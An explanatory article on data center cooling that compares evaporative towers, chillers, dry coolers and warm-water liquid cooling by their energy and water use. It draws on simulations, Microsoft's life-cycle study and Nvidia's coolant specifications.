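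The term "closed loop" can also mislead buyers. In a closed-circuit tower, the building's water stays in sealed pipes, but the tower sprays them with other water, which evaporates. "Liquid cooled" is just as unclear, as Alston, Love and Haider (2026) point out in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, because it describes how heat leaves the servers, not how it leaves the building. An operator could therefore install CoolIT's equipment and still evaporate nearly as much water as before.

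### How operators measure efficiency

Operators use two ratios:

power usage effectiveness (PUE) = total energy ÷ computing energy

water usage effectiveness (WUE) = liters of water ÷ kWh of computing energy

A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting add 25 percent to the energy the computers use. The lowest possible PUE is 1.

PUE can understate the benefit of liquid cooling because it counts the energy used by server fans as computing energy. Suppose the chips use 100 kWh, their fans 10 kWh and everything else 40 kWh. The PUE is 150 ÷ 110, or 1.36. Removing the fans cuts total energy to 140 kWh but raises the PUE to 1.40.

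WUE leaves out the water that fills the cooling loops and the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity. When calculating WUE, some companies count all the water that enters the site, while others subtract water they send elsewhere for reuse.

### When does saving water cost electricity?

A chiller is a refrigeration machine, so it can cool water below the temperature of the outside air. It uses much more electricity than fans and pumps do. Many data centers pair chillers with evaporative towers, which reduce the electricity the chillers need.

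Alston and colleagues modeled a site in Michigan with 200 megawatts of computing, using pessimistic efficiency figures from a US Department of Energy report. Replacing a water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one cut on-site water use by 97 percent, from 6.45 million to 0.21 million cubic meters a year, but raised electricity use by 32 percent, from 3.08 to 4.06 terawatt-hours. The extra electricity averages about 112 megawatts, more than half of what the computers use. The increase should be much smaller at a well-run site.

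A dry cooler can avoid most of the electricity a chiller uses, because the chiller stays off when the outside air is cool enough and only fans and pumps run. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth as much electricity. A cooling tower's fans can also run slowly, but its spray pumps keep drawing power.

*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities across 19 climate zones, with coolant between 20°C and 50°C. Dry coolers had a lower PUE than cooling towers in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Towers had the lower PUE over a wider range of coolant temperatures in dry regions, where evaporation works best and water is often scarce.

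Operators can also save most of the water by evaporating it only in hot weather. In the simulation, a system that started evaporating water when the outside air reached 1°C had a median WUE of 1.21 liters per kWh. Starting at 20°C instead cut the median to 0.37, and starting at 30°C cut it to 0.03.

### Why warmer coolant helps

A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air. As a rule of thumb, Masanet assumes that it can get within 5°C. The CDU's approach adds a further gap:

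hottest usable outside air = coolant temperature − CDU approach − 5°C

Nvidia specifies coolant at up to 45°C for its Vera Rubin racks. With CoolIT's CHx2000, which has a 5°C approach at full load, dry coolers would be enough until the outside air reached 35°C. The CHx 3000's 3°C approach raises that limit to 37°C. If the chips needed coolant at 30°C, the limit with the CHx 3000 would be only 22°C, and many sites would need a chiller for much of the summer. Nvidia's 45°C specification therefore raises the limit by 15°C over a 30°C one, compared with the 2°C gained from Ecolab's new CDU.

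NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says dry coolers can provide efficient cooling for much of the year. Ali Heydari, who directs Nvidia's data center cooling, told DataCenterNews that the company's reference design consumes no water, and that some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year. Those roughly 88 hours would be among the hottest of the year, when air conditioning already strains many power grids. Engadget's *NVIDIA data center hardware is being cooled with water* cautions that operators can't expect the same results in a desert as in the mountains.

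Zhang and colleagues' results broadly support Nvidia. In their simulation, coolant at 45°C let dry coolers work without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year on 77 percent of the world's land. Dry coolers needed coolant at 49°C to do this in every climate zone, while evaporative towers needed only 33°C. The share of land makes the result look better than it is, though, because it includes large cold regions with few data centers.

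Older racks benefit less. Ecolab says its platform also suits Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks, but those racks release more than a tenth of their heat into the room. Water at 45°C is too warm to cool that air, so the building needs separate cooling for the air.

Warm coolant can also raise the chips' electricity use, because hotter chips leak more current. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues found that tower-cooled data centers used the least total energy with coolant at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, PUE kept improving even though total energy use rose. It isn't clear how far this applies to Rubin. TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* reports no loss of performance at 45°C, but a chip could run just as fast and still use more power.

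### What have studies and operators found?

The broadest study is a life-cycle assessment that Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in 2025. They spent more than two years comparing air cooling, cold plates and two kinds of immersion cooling. They counted the energy, water and greenhouse gas emissions from making, running and disposing of the equipment.

According to Microsoft, switching from air cooling to cold plates could cut energy demand and emissions by about 15 percent and water use by 30 to 50 percent over a data center's life. Immersion cooling gave similar results. Switching to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85 to 90 percent regardless of the cooling method, so the source of power affects emissions far more than the type of cooling does.

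A 30 to 50 percent cut in water use is valuable, but it doesn't bring water use close to zero. The study covered ordinary processors rather than AI chips, though Microsoft expects similar improvements for AI chips. Some suppliers did not share data, so the researchers estimated part of the manufacturing impact. Microsoft was already installing cold plates, so it had an interest in the result.

Ko and colleagues found a much larger energy saving when they simulated a mid-sized data center in Tampa, Florida. They compared air cooling with liquid cooling that used 45°C facility water and dry coolers. With liquid cooling, PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, WUE fell from 3.45 to zero, and total energy use fell by 37.9 percent.

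More than half of that energy saving came from removing the servers' fans. By those figures, the fans used about 29 percent of the air-cooled site's computing energy, which seems high. If the fans used 10 percent and both PUEs stayed the same, the total saving would be about 21 percent.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that liquid cooling with coolant at 30°C saves 25 to 56 percent of cooling energy. If cooling takes 20 percent of a site's electricity, that is 5 to 11 percent of the total, which is closer to Microsoft's result than to the Tampa result.

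Field evidence is thinner. There appear to be no public before-and-after measurements from a data center that switched to direct-to-chip liquid cooling. The nearest substitute is Microsoft's record of its own data centers. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, by Microsoft executives Priest and Solomon, reports that the company's average WUE fell from 2.3 liters per kWh in its first generation of data centers to 0.27 in 2025. Trellis' *Microsoft reaches water efficiency milestone* reports that Amazon's WUE is even lower.

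Liquid cooling can't explain most of Microsoft's improvement. The company made outside air its main cooling method as early as 2008, adding water only when the temperature rose above 29°C, and it introduced its liquid-cooled design without evaporation only in 2024. Its record does show how much depends on the way heat leaves the building:

| Cooling method at Microsoft | Water per data center, million liters a year |
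|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | 750–1,150 |
| Hybrid coolers that evaporate water in hot weather | 350–425 |
| Outside air, with water on hot days | 0–300 |
| Air-cooled chillers | 0 |
| Liquid-cooled AI data centers | 0 |

The zero for liquid-cooled sites refers to water used for cooling during operation. Microsoft designed those sites to avoid evaporation, so the same racks connected to a cooling tower would use water.

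### Water at power plants and chip factories

Many power plants evaporate water to cool themselves, so a data center's electricity has a water cost as well:

total water per kWh of computing = WUE + PUE × liters per kWh of electricity

In the Michigan model, generating the data center's electricity consumed about 1.46 liters of water per kWh. The table applies that figure to both the Michigan and Tampa examples. Tampa's real figure would differ, but using one number makes the designs easier to compare.

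| Design | On-site water, liters per kWh of computing | PUE | Power-plant water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, water-cooled chiller | 3.68 | 1.76 | 2.56 | 6.24 |
| Michigan, air-cooled chiller | 0.12 | 2.32 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| Tampa, air-cooled servers | 3.45 | 1.43 | 2.09 | 5.54 |
| Tampa, liquid-cooled servers with dry coolers | 0 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The air-cooled chiller reduces total water use even though it uses a lot of electricity. Warm liquid cooling reduces it further because it cuts water use both on site and at power plants. It still leaves 1.83 liters per kWh, so a data center that evaporates no water on site can have a substantial water footprint. Much of that water may come from other river basins, which helps the data center's neighbors but not people near the power plants.

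Solar and wind power would remove most of the remaining water use. Alston and colleagues put water use at about 0.1 liters per kWh for solar panels and zero for wind. On solar power alone, the Tampa design would need about 0.12 liters of water per kWh of computing.

Hydropower's water use is harder to judge because water evaporates from reservoirs with or without data centers. Masanet gives U.S. estimates of 4.32 and 84 liters per kWh, depending on how much of the evaporation the analyst attributes to electricity. Alston and colleagues count none of this evaporation.

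Researchers know less about the water that goes into making chips. Masanet leaves it out, partly because few studies cover it. Alston and colleagues also leave it out, but Microsoft's life-cycle study included manufacturing. Liquid cooling does little to reduce this water use, but Ecolab's other large purchase, Ovivo, might. If a chip factory went from recycling about 5 percent of its water to Beck's goal of 95 percent, it would need about 95 percent less fresh water.

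### How much water does a data center use?

The News International's article about Beck begins by saying that one AI data center can use "millions of gallons of water a day". It does not attribute this figure to Beck, but uses it to explain why Ecolab spent so much on CoolIT and Ovivo.

The claim is true of some very large sites. Nvidia says a conventional tower system uses about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, according to DataCenterNews. That works out to 1.1 liters per kWh, close to the median in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. At that rate, a data center would need about 140 megawatts to use 1 million gallons a day and 280 megawatts to use 2 million. In the pessimistic Michigan example, a 200-megawatt data center would use 4.7 million gallons a day.

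Many existing sites use less. Microsoft's tower-cooled data centers average about 540,000 to 830,000 gallons a day. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, or just under 1 million a day, but that was still 29 percent of the city's water.

The Dalles also shows why Beck calls water a more urgent limit than electricity. "We can generate power; we can't generate water," he told the paper. A grid can carry power over long distances, but a town with little spare water can't easily bring in more. Generating power often uses water, though, so the two limits are connected.

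Estimates of national water use are very uncertain. Using published assumptions, Masanet calculates that data centers in the United States could consume between 66 billion and 1.5 trillion liters on site in 2030, or about 17 billion to 400 billion gallons. Ecolab aims to help its customers save 300 billion gallons a year by 2030. If the low estimate is right, ending all on-site water use at American data centers would achieve only about 6 percent of that goal.

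### Will growth cancel out the savings?

If computing grows by 18 percent, it cancels out a 15 percent cut in energy per unit of computing, as in Microsoft's life-cycle study. That would happen within a year if AI computing power grows by 19 to 26 percent a year, as the expectations Beck cited imply.

More efficient cooling can also encourage operators to add computers. A data center with a 100-megawatt grid connection can run 70 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.43 and 80 megawatts at 1.25. An operator who uses the extra 10 megawatts gets 14 percent more computing but saves no energy. Ecolab advertises this as a benefit, saying its new platform will unlock "greater computing capacity", according to Climate Control News. Liquid cooling also allows racks that air could not cool, so some of the computing it serves might not exist without it.

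Liquid cooling may not reduce total energy and water use, but its defenders can reasonably argue that much of this growth would happen anyway and would use more of both with older equipment. The extra computing also has value.

The outlook is better for on-site water, because dry coolers evaporate none, however many data centers use them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI data centers in China would consume about 192 billion liters in 2028 if they all used evaporative liquid cooling. Dry coolers would eliminate nearly all of that on-site use. Masanet's high and low estimates for the United States differ by a factor of two in computing energy but by a factor of 11 in water per kWh, so the choice of cooling could affect on-site water use more than the amount of computing does.

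Priest and Solomon say Microsoft replenished more water than it withdrew in its 2025 financial year, through projects such as repairing leaks and restoring wetlands. These projects can help when they are close to the data centers, but repairing a leak in one river basin doesn't relieve a shortage in another.

Better cooling can't reduce a data center's energy use as much as dry coolers can reduce its water use. At a PUE of 1.25, even perfect cooling and power equipment would cut a site's electricity use by only 20 percent. The computers use the rest, and their consumption will keep growing unless chips and software improve in efficiency faster than demand rises.
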